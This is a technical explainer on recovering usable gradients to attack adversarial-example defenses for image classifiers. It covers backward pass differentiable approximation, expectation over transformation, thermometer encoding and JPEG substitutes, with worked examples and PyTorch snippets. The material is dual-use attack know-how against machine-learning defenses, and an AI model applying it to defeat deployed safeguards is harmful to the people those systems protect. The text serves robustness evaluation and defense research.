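# Backward pass differentiable approximation and other ways to recover gradients when attacking adversarial defenses

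## How gradient-based attacks work and how a defense can break them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the problem uses image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which change the model, its training or its input to make such alterations harmless. Many of these defenses did well in their original tests but failed when other people attacked them. Often the original test had used an attack that follows the model's gradient, the list of derivatives that shows how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes. The defense had made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Attackers have since found several ways to recover a usable search direction. One is backward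 pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defense unchanged but computes derivatives from a simpler approximation of it.

To make "slightly" precise, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call $x'$ a valid adversarial example for an input $x$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Under the $\ell_2$ distance, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but keep using them because they are well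 defined and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Researchers who propose a defense usually claim that it is robust in the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defense. If the defense draws random numbers while classifying an input, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draws. This setting follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret. Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack, so the result depends on which attack is used.

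### The attack as a search

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

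where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the true label and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes within the budget. The standard way to attack it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the nearest point within the budget, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500 with a budget of 0.031, a step of 0.010 and a derivative that stays positive, the first three steps move it to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The fourth step would move it to 0.540, so the projection puts it at 0.531. An older attack,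 the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of length $\epsilon$.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the input with the highest loss, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture concerns networks whose gradients are useful for finding high-loss inputs.

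### A defense in front of the classifier

Many defenses leave a trained classifier $f$ as it is and put a preprocessing step $g$ in front of it, for instance a denoiser or a compressor, so that the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. Usually $g(x) \approx x$, because the classifier still has to recognize the picture. The attacker now needs the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$, the image before preprocessing. Writing $z = g(x)$, the chain rule gives

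$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

$J_g$ is the Jacobian of $g$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output pixel $i$ with respect to input pixel $j$. Its transpose translates a direction that hurts the classifier into a direction in the space that the attacker controls. (Software never builds this matrix, which would be enormous. Backpropagation computes the product directly.)

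A two-pixel example shows the effect of the first factor. Suppose $g$ replaces both pixels with their average, so that every entry of $J_g$ is 1/2, and the gradient at the classifier's input is $(4, -2)$. An attacker who ignores $g$ raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves the average, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Multiplying the gradient by $J_g^{\top}$ gives $(1, 1)$, so the attacker should raise both pixels instead. Raising each by $\alpha$ increases the loss by $2\alpha$.

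*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) found the same mistake in the evaluation of a denoising network that had won a defense competition. The original "white-box" test used images optimized against the classifier without the denoiser, and the defended model kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with changes limited to 2 brightness levels. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. This took no special technique because the denoiser was fully differentiable.

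### How the gradient gets lost

Attacks need special techniques when one of the two factors in the chain rule is missing or misleading. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not help find adversarial examples that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily causes masking, and distinguishes three kinds.

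**Shattered gradients** are nonexistent or incorrect, typically because $g$ contains an operation without a useful derivative. Suppose $g$ rounds each pixel to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels. Pixels at 0.480 and 0.481 both become 0.429, so the derivative there is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can raise the pixel from 0.480 to 0.511, which $g$ rounds to 0.571. This changes the classifier's input by more than four times the budget, and the attacker can't detect that change from the gradient.

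**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that randomize the network or its input, for example by resizing each image to a random size. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to some pixel is $+3$ in 40% of the random draws and $-1$ in the other 60%. The average is $+0.6$, so raising the pixel raises the expected loss. But an attacker who takes one draw per step and follows the sign of its derivative will lower the pixel in about 60% of steps.

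**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when $g$ is a long loop, such as a purifier that makes many small updates to move the image towards a generative model's learned distribution of natural images. The chain rule multiplies together the Jacobians of all the updates. Over 100 updates, scaling the derivative by 0.9 each time multiplies it by $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$ in total, while scaling it by 1.1 each time multiplies it by $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$.

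A small derivative alone would not hurt PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs. But rounding errors can exceed a tiny derivative, and in 32-bit arithmetic the product of about a thousand factors of 0.9 rounds to exactly zero. A large derivative is a problem because it can hold only over a short distance. The output of $g$ lies between 0 and 1, so a slope of 13,800 can persist over at most 0.00007 of a pixel's range. A PGD step of 0.01 is more than a hundred times longer, so the derivative, though correct where the attacker computes it, no longer describes $g$ where the step lands.

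All three examples concern $J_g$. The second factor can also fail, even in an undefended model. Classifiers produce raw scores, called logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. If the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and all the others to exactly 0, this gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem, called saturation, in networks trained to tell filled from empty bubbles on ballots. For one ordinary 20-layer network, all 1,000 bubble images tested gave a zero gradient at the first step. Athalye and colleagues count numerical problems as a cause of shattered gradients, so saturation could be included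 there, but it needs a different fix.

| Failure | What the attacker sees | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradient | Zero, undefined or wrong derivative | BPDA: real defense forward, derivative of a similar smooth function backward |
| Stochastic gradient | A different direction at every draw | Expectation over transformation (EOT): average the gradient over many draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradient | Values too small or too large after a long chain | Change of variable: search only among inputs that the defense leaves unchanged |
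| Saturated output | Exactly zero at the softmax | A loss computed on the logits |
| No usable derivative, whatever the cause | Nothing to follow | Gradient-free search, which compares the model's outputs at nearby inputs |

The first three pairings come from Athalye and colleagues, who did not treat them as exclusive. They used BPDA against PixelDefend, a purifier that is hard to differentiate through because it involves a long chain of computations. They combined BPDA with EOT against image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones and is both random and non-differentiable. Their survey covered nine defenses from one 2018 conference, all claiming white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two, whose claims held up, used adversarial training, which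 trains the network on adversarial examples.

Adversarial training can also go wrong, without any identifiable component causing the failure. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. It classified 71% of clean test images correctly and 88.5% of FGSM examples at the same budget, so the attack improved its accuracy. The network had learned to defeat the attack used in its training, but its accuracy under PGD was 0%. When Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for networks of this kind, it rose sharply close to the image and then dropped quickly, so a single long step like FGSM's overshoots the peak.

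### Why a bad search direction errs only one way

The techniques in the table give approximate, averaged or estimated directions, but a successful attack is still valid because the attacker uses these directions only to search for adversarial examples, not to verify them. Once the search has produced a candidate $x'$, the attacker checks that it lies within the budget and runs it through the real defended model, including every rounding step and purifier. If the model misclassifies $x'$, it is an adversarial example, regardless of how the attacker found it. A bad direction can therefore only make the attacker miss adversarial examples.

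Uesato and colleagues state this formally. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average loss when every input is replaced by the worst one within the budget, and $\hat{L}(\theta, a)$ the average loss on the inputs that a particular attack $a$ finds. Then

$$\hat{L}(\theta, a) \le L(\theta),$$

and they call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. In terms of accuracy the inequality turns round: measured robust accuracy is never below true robust accuracy. Say that 300 of 1,000 test images have no adversarial example within the budget. A perfect attack reports 30%. An attack that succeeds on only 200 of the other 700 reports 80%, and no valid attack reports 25%.

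Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so when two attacks disagree about the same model and budget, the lower figure is closer to the truth. Pooling the results image by image can tighten the bound further. If two attacks each leave 60% robust accuracy, between 20% and 60% of the images survive both, depending on how much the attacks' successes overlap. The gap between attacks can be large. When Uesato and colleagues replicated PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, at a budget of 8 levels, the strongest attack from its original evaluation left 75% accuracy, while their gradient-free attack left about 10%. Since the 10% is also only an upper bound, at least 65 points of the 75% came from obscurity.

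An attacker who keeps trying the same image against a randomized defense can wait for a random draw on which the model errs and count that as a success. In their tests of two such defenses, Athalye and colleagues therefore also reported a stricter count, in which an attack succeeded only if the model was wrong in all 10 of 10 draws.

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, and anyone can check it by running the input again. A failed attack can mean that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed it, and the robust accuracy figure is the same in both cases. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs only one that does.

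A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when quite different attacks fail on the same images. On a network trained with PGD examples, PGD failed and Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Gomes tested a similar network and measured 29.5% accuracy under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks. For a published defense called Adversarial Interpolation, accuracy was 73.5% under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack.

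Athalye and colleagues list signs that a gradient-based search has gone wrong, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack with an unlimited budget leaving some images correctly classified. (With no limit, the attacker could turn every image the same grey, so the classifier could not tell them apart.) Researchers still use these checks. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports 400-step PGD with a very large budget against purifiers built on image compression. Every model failed except Hyperprior, and the paper attributes this exception to gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies three of the checks to a new defense and presents the results as consistent with gradients that are not masked.

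Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, though. Feature Scatter, another defense in Gomes's comparison, dropped to 0% accuracy under PGD with an unlimited budget, as it should. At 8/255, a gradient-free attack reduced its accuracy to 67%, barely below the 67.5% under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39%.

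## Treating a defense component as the identity on the backward pass

Rounding a pixel to one of eight levels has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but the rounded value is always close to the original. In the simplest form of BPDA, an attacker therefore applies the real rounding step on the forward pass and treats it as the identity function, $x \mapsto x$, on the backward pass. This replaces the Jacobian of the rounding step with the identity matrix $I$.

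### From training to attacks

The trick was first a way to train networks that contain on/off units. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied units whose output $h$ is randomly 1 or 0, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the unit's input $a$. Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$, but $h$ jumps between two values, so its derivative is infinite at the jump and zero everywhere else. They credit the remedy to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton: on the backward pass, treat the jump as the identity, so that

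$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

Bengio and colleagues named this the straight-through estimator. It is biased, meaning that its average over many random draws differs from the true derivative of the expected loss. It has the right sign for a single layer of units, but they warn that this isn't guaranteed when the gradient passes through further hidden layers. It still trained well in a small experiment on handwritten digits, where 2,000 such units switched parts of a network on and off. Its test error was 1.39%, the lowest of seven variants, compared with 1.89% for an unbiased estimator. *MuProp* (2015), which proposes another unbiased method, describes the straight-through estimator as biased but low in variance, and reports clearly better results than it on some tasks.

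Biased gradients do less harm in an attack than in training. In training they determine the final weights, whereas an attacker uses them only to search. The identity is also a closer match for the denoiser or compressor in a defense, which returns almost the same picture it received, than for an on/off unit in a network being trained. An on/off unit can turn an input of 5 into 1, so the identity gets the direction of the effect right but not its size.

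### The approximation and the algorithm

For a classifier $f$ behind a preprocessing step $g$, the chain rule gives the exact gradient as $J_g(x)^{\top}$ times the gradient at the classifier's input. Athalye and colleagues reason that if $g(x) \approx x$, the derivative of $g$ is approximately that of the identity. Putting $I$ in place of $J_g(x)$ leaves

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

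The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier alone, at the preprocessed image, and applies it to the original image. Nothing has to be differentiated inside $g$, which can be any program that takes an image and returns one, such as an ordinary JPEG encoder. Combined with PGD, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the real preprocessor on the current image: $z = g(x^t)$.
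3. Compute $v$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, by backpropagating through $f$ only.
4. Update the image before preprocessing: $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(v))$.
5. Classify $x^{t+1}$ with the full model $f(g(\cdot))$. Stop if the label is wrong, otherwise return to step 2.

Step 4 has to start from $x^t$, not $z$. If the attacker carried the rounded image into the next iteration, the rounding would cancel every small step and the attack would make no progress.

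Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, present an attack library for the PyTorch framework that includes a wrapper for this purpose. Its `forwardsub` argument takes the substitute function, here the identity:

```python
defense_bpda = BPDAWrapper(defense, forwardsub=lambda x: x)
defended = nn.Sequential(defense_bpda, classifier)
attack = LinfPGDAttack(defended, eps=0.15, eps_iter=0.005, nb_iter=1000)
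x_adv = attack.perturb(x, y)
```

One line of plain PyTorch has the same effect: `z = x + (g(x) - x).detach()`. The value of `z` is $g(x)$, but PyTorch treats the detached part as a constant, so the derivative of `z` with respect to `x` is 1.

### A worked example

Let $g(x) = \mathrm{round}(7x)/7$, which rounds each pixel to 3 bits, and take the two-pixel image $x = (0.40, 0.60)$. The classifier computes the score $2u_1 - u_2 - 0.2$, where $u = g(x)$, and outputs the correct class when the score is positive, so the attacker wants to lower the score.

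The true derivative is zero, so ordinary PGD does not change the input. With the identity substitute, the gradient of the score is $(2, -1)$, so at each step the attacker lowers the first pixel by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01.

| Step | Pixels | $7x$ | Rounded pixels | Real score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.60) | (2.80, 4.20) | (3/7, 4/7) | 0.086 | 0.00 |
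| 1 | (0.39, 0.61) | (2.73, 4.27) | (3/7, 4/7) | 0.086 | −0.03 |
| 4 | (0.36, 0.64) | (2.52, 4.48) | (3/7, 4/7) | 0.086 | −0.12 |
| 5 | (0.35, 0.65) | (2.45, 4.55) | (2/7, 5/7) | −0.343 | −0.15 |

The real score doesn't change for the first four steps. On the fifth, both pixels cross a rounding threshold and the class flips, after a total change of 0.05 per pixel. With a budget of 0.031, the projection would hold the pixels at $(0.369, 0.631)$ and the attack would fail. No attack could succeed within that budget, because every image in it rounds to the same two values.

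### When the borrowed direction helps

The attack makes progress if moving $x$ along $v$ makes $g(x)$ move in a direction that also raises the loss. Let $J$ describe how $g$ responds on average to changes of the size that the attacker makes, so that $g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx J\delta$. This average can differ greatly from the derivative at a point. For rounding, $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere, but over a distance of several levels the output rises as much as the input does, so $J$ is close to $I$. To first order, a step of $\alpha v$ then changes the loss by

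$$v \cdot \big(g(x+\alpha v) - g(x)\big) \approx \alpha\, v \cdot Jv,$$

and the step helps when $v \cdot Jv > 0$. If $J = I$, this quantity is the squared length of $v$ and always positive. It stays positive as long as $J$ differs from $I$ by a matrix that cannot stretch any vector to its own length or beyond.

PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the condition becomes $v \cdot J\,\mathrm{sgn}(v) > 0$, which can fail even when $v \cdot Jv > 0$. In the two-pixel averaging filter described earlier, every entry of $J$ is 1/2. If $v = (4, -2)$, then $v \cdot Jv = 2$, so an attacker who steps along $v$ makes progress. But the signs of $v$ are $(1, -1)$, which $J$ maps to $(0, 0)$, so stepping along the signs makes no progress.

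If $g(x)$ is always close to $x$, it must roughly follow $x$ over longer distances, even though the slope of $g$ at a single point can be far from 1, as with rounding. Suppose $g$ never changes any pixel by more than $\eta$, and the attacker has moved every pixel by $s$ in the direction that $v$ indicates. At worst, $g$ pushed a pixel forward by $\eta$ before the move and pushes it back by $\eta$ afterwards. Every output pixel therefore moves at least $s - 2\eta$ in the intended direction, so to first order the attack is certain to make progress once $s > 2\eta$.

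For 3-bit rounding, $\eta$ is 1/14 and the bound requires a move of 1/7, or about 0.143, which is more than most perturbation budgets allow. The attack can succeed with a much smaller move, as in the example, because some pixels start near a threshold. Rounding also never moves a pixel the wrong way, since the output rises or stays the same when the input rises. The first-order estimate can still be wrong, because a pixel that crosses a threshold jumps by 0.143, and the classifier's gradient at the old value may not accurately predict the loss at the new one.

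An attacker needs a substitute other than the identity for components that move or replace the content of the image. If $g$ mirrors the picture, for example, $J$ moves each pixel's change to the other side, so $v \cdot Jv$ can have either sign.

### Why the real component stays in the forward pass

Dropping $g$ altogether and attacking $f$ can produce an input that doesn't fool the real model. Without rounding, the score is already negative after one step (last column of the table), so the attacker would stop at $(0.39, 0.61)$, which the real model still classifies correctly. The original evaluation of the competition denoiser made this mistake.

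Besides stopping too early, an attack that also uses the identity on the forward pass computes the gradient at the wrong point. The defended classifier only receives $g(x)$, and its gradient there can differ from its gradient at $x$. Athalye and colleagues tried using the substitute on both passes. This was completely ineffective against the purifier PixelDefend, and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel into a string of bits.

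BPDA usually needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients because each step is slightly off. How many more depends on the angle between $v$ and the exact gradient. If the cosine of that angle is 0.2, a short step along $v$ raises the loss by a fifth as much as an equally long step along the exact gradient, so the attacker needs roughly five times as many steps. Flat stretches in the loss add more iterations. In the example, the loss showed no progress during the first four steps, so an attack that stops when the loss stalls would have ended too soon.

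Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. Advertorch's tutorial, *Attack, Defense, and BPDA*, attacks an undefended handwritten-digit network with 40 steps of 0.01, but takes 1,000 steps of 0.005 when the same network is behind JPEG compression, 5-bit rounding and a median filter. It uses the identity substitute for all three defenses together. Both attacks have a perturbation budget of 0.15.

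### Five input transformations

The best-known test of the method was against the defenses in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017). Guo and colleagues tried five ways of altering an image before it reaches an ImageNet classifier. They argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random, and they thought median filtering would probably be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. Their two preferred transformations, total variance minimization and image quilting, have both properties.

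| Transformation | Setting | Random | Attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Average the predictions over 30 enlarged crops | Yes | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | Round to 3 bits | No | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | Quality 75 out of 100 | No | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variance minimization | Drop each pixel with probability 1/2, then rebuild the smoothest image that fits the rest | Yes | EOT and BPDA |
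| Image quilting | Rebuild the image from 5×5 patches of clean photographs, picked at random from the ten nearest matches | Yes | EOT and BPDA |

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the attacker never knew the transformation and at most knew the network. Networks retrained on transformed images classified up to half of the adversarial images correctly when the attacker had access to them. At the smallest budget, the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60%, a result Athalye and colleagues reproduced with a different classifier. They then attacked each transformation separately with full knowledge of it, on 1,000 random test images. Accuracy under the strongest defense fell from over 60% to 0%. The attack also produced a specific wrong class, chosen at random beforehand, every time, which is harder than causing just any error.

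The paper is inconsistent about the budget. Its text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel and a "normalized" change of 0.01, while its summary table gives 0.005. Guo and colleagues define the normalized figure as the length of the change divided by the length of the image. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so a root-mean-square change of 0.05 can't have a normalized value below 0.05. A root-mean-square change of 0.005 has a normalized value of 0.01 if the typical pixel value is about 0.5, which is plausible. So the intended budget was probably 0.005, or slightly more than one of the 256 brightness levels.

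Not all of the fall from 60% to 0% is due to BPDA, because the second attacker also knew which transformation to expect. The cleanest evidence for the identity substitute comes from bit-depth reduction and JPEG, which are deterministic and were attacked without any other special technique. Even there, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the substitute from that of the extra knowledge, though a gradient-based attack could have made little use of that knowledge without some substitute. Guo and colleagues later told Athalye and colleagues that Guo's defense may hold up better when the attacker lacks full information about the quilting process, but that protection would depend on secrecy and wouldn't show white-box robustness.

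### What rounding does protect

A successful attack on 3-bit rounding of photographs does not show that rounding never helps. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested rounding on several datasets. They used BPDA with a smooth approximation of the rounding function instead of the identity, so their results are better evidence about rounding than about the choice of substitute. All the networks below were trained normally, without adversarial examples or rounded images.

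| Dataset | Levels | Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Clean accuracy with rounding | Robust accuracy with rounding | Robust accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2 | 0.3 | 98.76% | 75.39% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2 | 0.1 | 77.18% | 38.07% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8 | 0.008 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.008 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 4.20% |
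| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 8 | 0.031 | 95.06% | 18.28% | 7.83% |

On CIFAR-10, rounding pixel values to eight levels raises robust accuracy by about five points and lowers clean accuracy by eleven. The attacker can change each value by at most 2 brightness levels, while the rounding thresholds are about 36 apart. If pixel values were evenly spread, only about 11% would be close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push them across. But an image has 3,072 values, so that is still over 300, and each one that crosses changes by about 36 brightness levels instead of 2. Retraining the network on rounded images raised robust accuracy to 28.13%, which, like the other robust accuracy figures, is only an upper bound.

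MNIST is different because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. With two levels, the threshold is at 0.5, and a perturbation of at most 0.3 can move a pixel across it only if the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues found that about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median image can change level, so even a perfect gradient would not let an attacker change the level of the rest.

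For smaller budgets, they could prove this without relying on any attack. Their method lists every rounded image an attacker could produce from a given input and checks that the classifier labels all of them correctly. With two-level rounding in front of an adversarially trained network, it certified 96.43% of the MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1. At 0.3 it certified only 4.31%, mainly because the list was too long to check for most images. The 75% in the table was measured at a budget of 0.3, so it depends on the failure of one attack.

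## Smooth and learned substitutes for components that change the input

The identity function is a poor substitute for defense components that turn each pixel into a string of bits or shift the whole image far from the original. For these, the attacker needs another function whose derivative approximates how the component's output changes with its input.

Athalye and colleagues define BPDA for any layer of a network, not only for a preprocessor in front of it. Suppose layer $i$ computes $b = f^i(a)$ and has no useful derivative. The attacker picks a differentiable function $h$ with $h(a) \approx f^i(a)$, runs the real layer on the forward pass, and on the backward pass computes

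$$\nabla_a L \approx J_h(a)^{\top}\,\nabla_b L\Big|_{b=f^i(a)}.$$

All other layers keep their own derivatives. The PyTorch line for the identity becomes `b = h(a) + (f_i(a) - h(a)).detach()`.

The attack uses only the slope of $h$, so a constant error in its output does no harm. However, the slope can be wrong even when the output error is small. For example, $f^i(a) + 0.01\sin(1000a)$ never differs from the real layer by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. As with the identity, the slope of $h$ should match the layer's average response to changes of the size the attacker makes.

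An attacker can often rewrite the component in differentiable form. For example, if a defense mirrors the image, the exact backward pass mirrors the gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used this approach against a defense designed to stop attacks that change only a few pixels. The defense expresses each image as a sum of wave patterns and keeps only the $k$ strongest. Choosing the patterns is discrete, but everything else is linear once the choice is fixed. The attack on the rewritten defense changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network in earlier work.

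### Thermometer encoding

When a component is discrete throughout, the attacker can replace it with a smooth relaxation. Thermometer encoding, the defense that turns pixels into bits, is the standard example. With $l$ levels, it represents a pixel value $x$ by $l$ bits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l.$$

The purpose is to stop the network from responding linearly to pixel values, which some researchers had blamed for adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit on the backward pass with a ramp:

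$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

For a pixel at 0.66 and ten levels, this gives:

| Level $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp rounded down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp rounded up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
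| Slope of ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding the ramp up gives the true code. Athalye and colleagues mistakenly write that rounding it down does, but that could give 1 only if $x$ were at least $1 + k/l$, which is impossible for a pixel between 0 and 1. The mistake doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the ramp's slope.

The gradient for this pixel is the sum of the network's gradients for levels 1 to 6, whose bits are on. Level 7 contributes nothing, although its bit is the next to change if the pixel gets brighter. Suppose the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first six bits add to $+0.6$ and the derivative for bit 7 is $-0.9$. The attacker will raise the pixel, but once it passes 0.7, bit 7 turns on and the loss falls by about 0.9. An S-shaped curve centered on each threshold would avoid this by giving levels 6 and 7 the most weight. The ramp still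 worked well enough, perhaps because trained networks respond similarly to neighboring levels.

With a budget of 0.031, the attacker can only move this pixel between 0.629 and 0.691, which isn't enough to change any of its bits. But if pixel values were evenly spread, about 56% of them would be close enough to a threshold to cross it.

Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, claimed to have raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%. Ordinary gradient descent cannot run on bits, so they had built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the encoded values. They also used seven steps of it to produce examples for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues compared it with BPDA at a budget of 0.031:

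| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, normal training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training with LS-PGA | 80% | 30% |

Even at about half that budget, BPDA reduced the normally trained network to 1% accuracy, so the encoding by itself gave no measurable protection. In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made on a different network, without any access to the defended one, had already reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%. This attack used less information than the white-box attack but lowered accuracy further, so the white-box attack was missing many adversarial examples.

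The 30% is also worse than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training without the encoding. Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the inputs that the training attack finds. On the normally trained network, LS-PGA failed on half of the images even though all of them had adversarial examples. If it fails that often during training, many of the images meant to be worst cases are fairly harmless. The network can also learn to defeat LS-PGA in particular, just as the network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples learned to defeat FGSM.

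Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several later defenses. One of them, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its adversarially trained version was less robust than a network that used adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the training attack was again too weak, because it used BPDA for the reconstruction but ignored the random choice of pixels.

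### JPEG with a derivative

Treating a whole JPEG encoder as the identity ignores which parts of a perturbation survive compression, but a differentiable JPEG implementation can account for them. JPEG separates brightness from color, usually stores color at a lower resolution, and divides the picture into small blocks. It then expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size $q$, and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by $q$ and reverses the earlier steps. Almost all of this is linear, so rounding is the main obstacle to getting useful gradients.

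Using the straight-through estimator for the rounding alone gains surprisingly little. If $D$ is the transform into wave patterns and $Q$ the diagonal matrix of step sizes, the Jacobian becomes

$$D^{-1} Q\, I\, Q^{-1} D = I.$$

The result is the identity again, apart from the loss of color resolution and the final clipping of pixel values. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this kind of layer to compute perturbations that protect photos of a person against DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator to depict that person. The resulting gradients are nearly the same as those in Athalye and colleagues' 2018 attack on JPEG, which passed gradients straight through the entire encoder, although the paper describes using the straight-through estimator for this purpose as novel.

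A substitute with a varying slope changes the direction. Let $u$ be the strength of a pattern divided by $q$, and let $[u]$ be $u$ rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Substitute for rounding | Formula | Slope at a whole number | Slope halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | $u$ | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic | $[u] + (u-[u])^3$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sine | $u - \sin(2\pi u)/2\pi$ | 0 | 2 |

Suppose $q = 40$ and two patterns have strengths 18 and 2. Both round to zero, so JPEG deletes them. The stronger one has $u = 0.45$, and if a small change raises $u$ above 0.5, the decoder restores the pattern with strength 40. The cubic has a slope of 0.61 for the stronger pattern and 0.0075 for the weaker one, so an attack with this substitute weights the stronger pattern 81 times as heavily, whereas the identity weights both equally.

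The slope is zero at whole numbers, so the gradient can almost vanish at the start of an attack. This happens if the clean image was already saved as a JPEG with the same settings, because nearly every $u$ is then close to a whole number. Starting from a random point within the budget avoids the problem.

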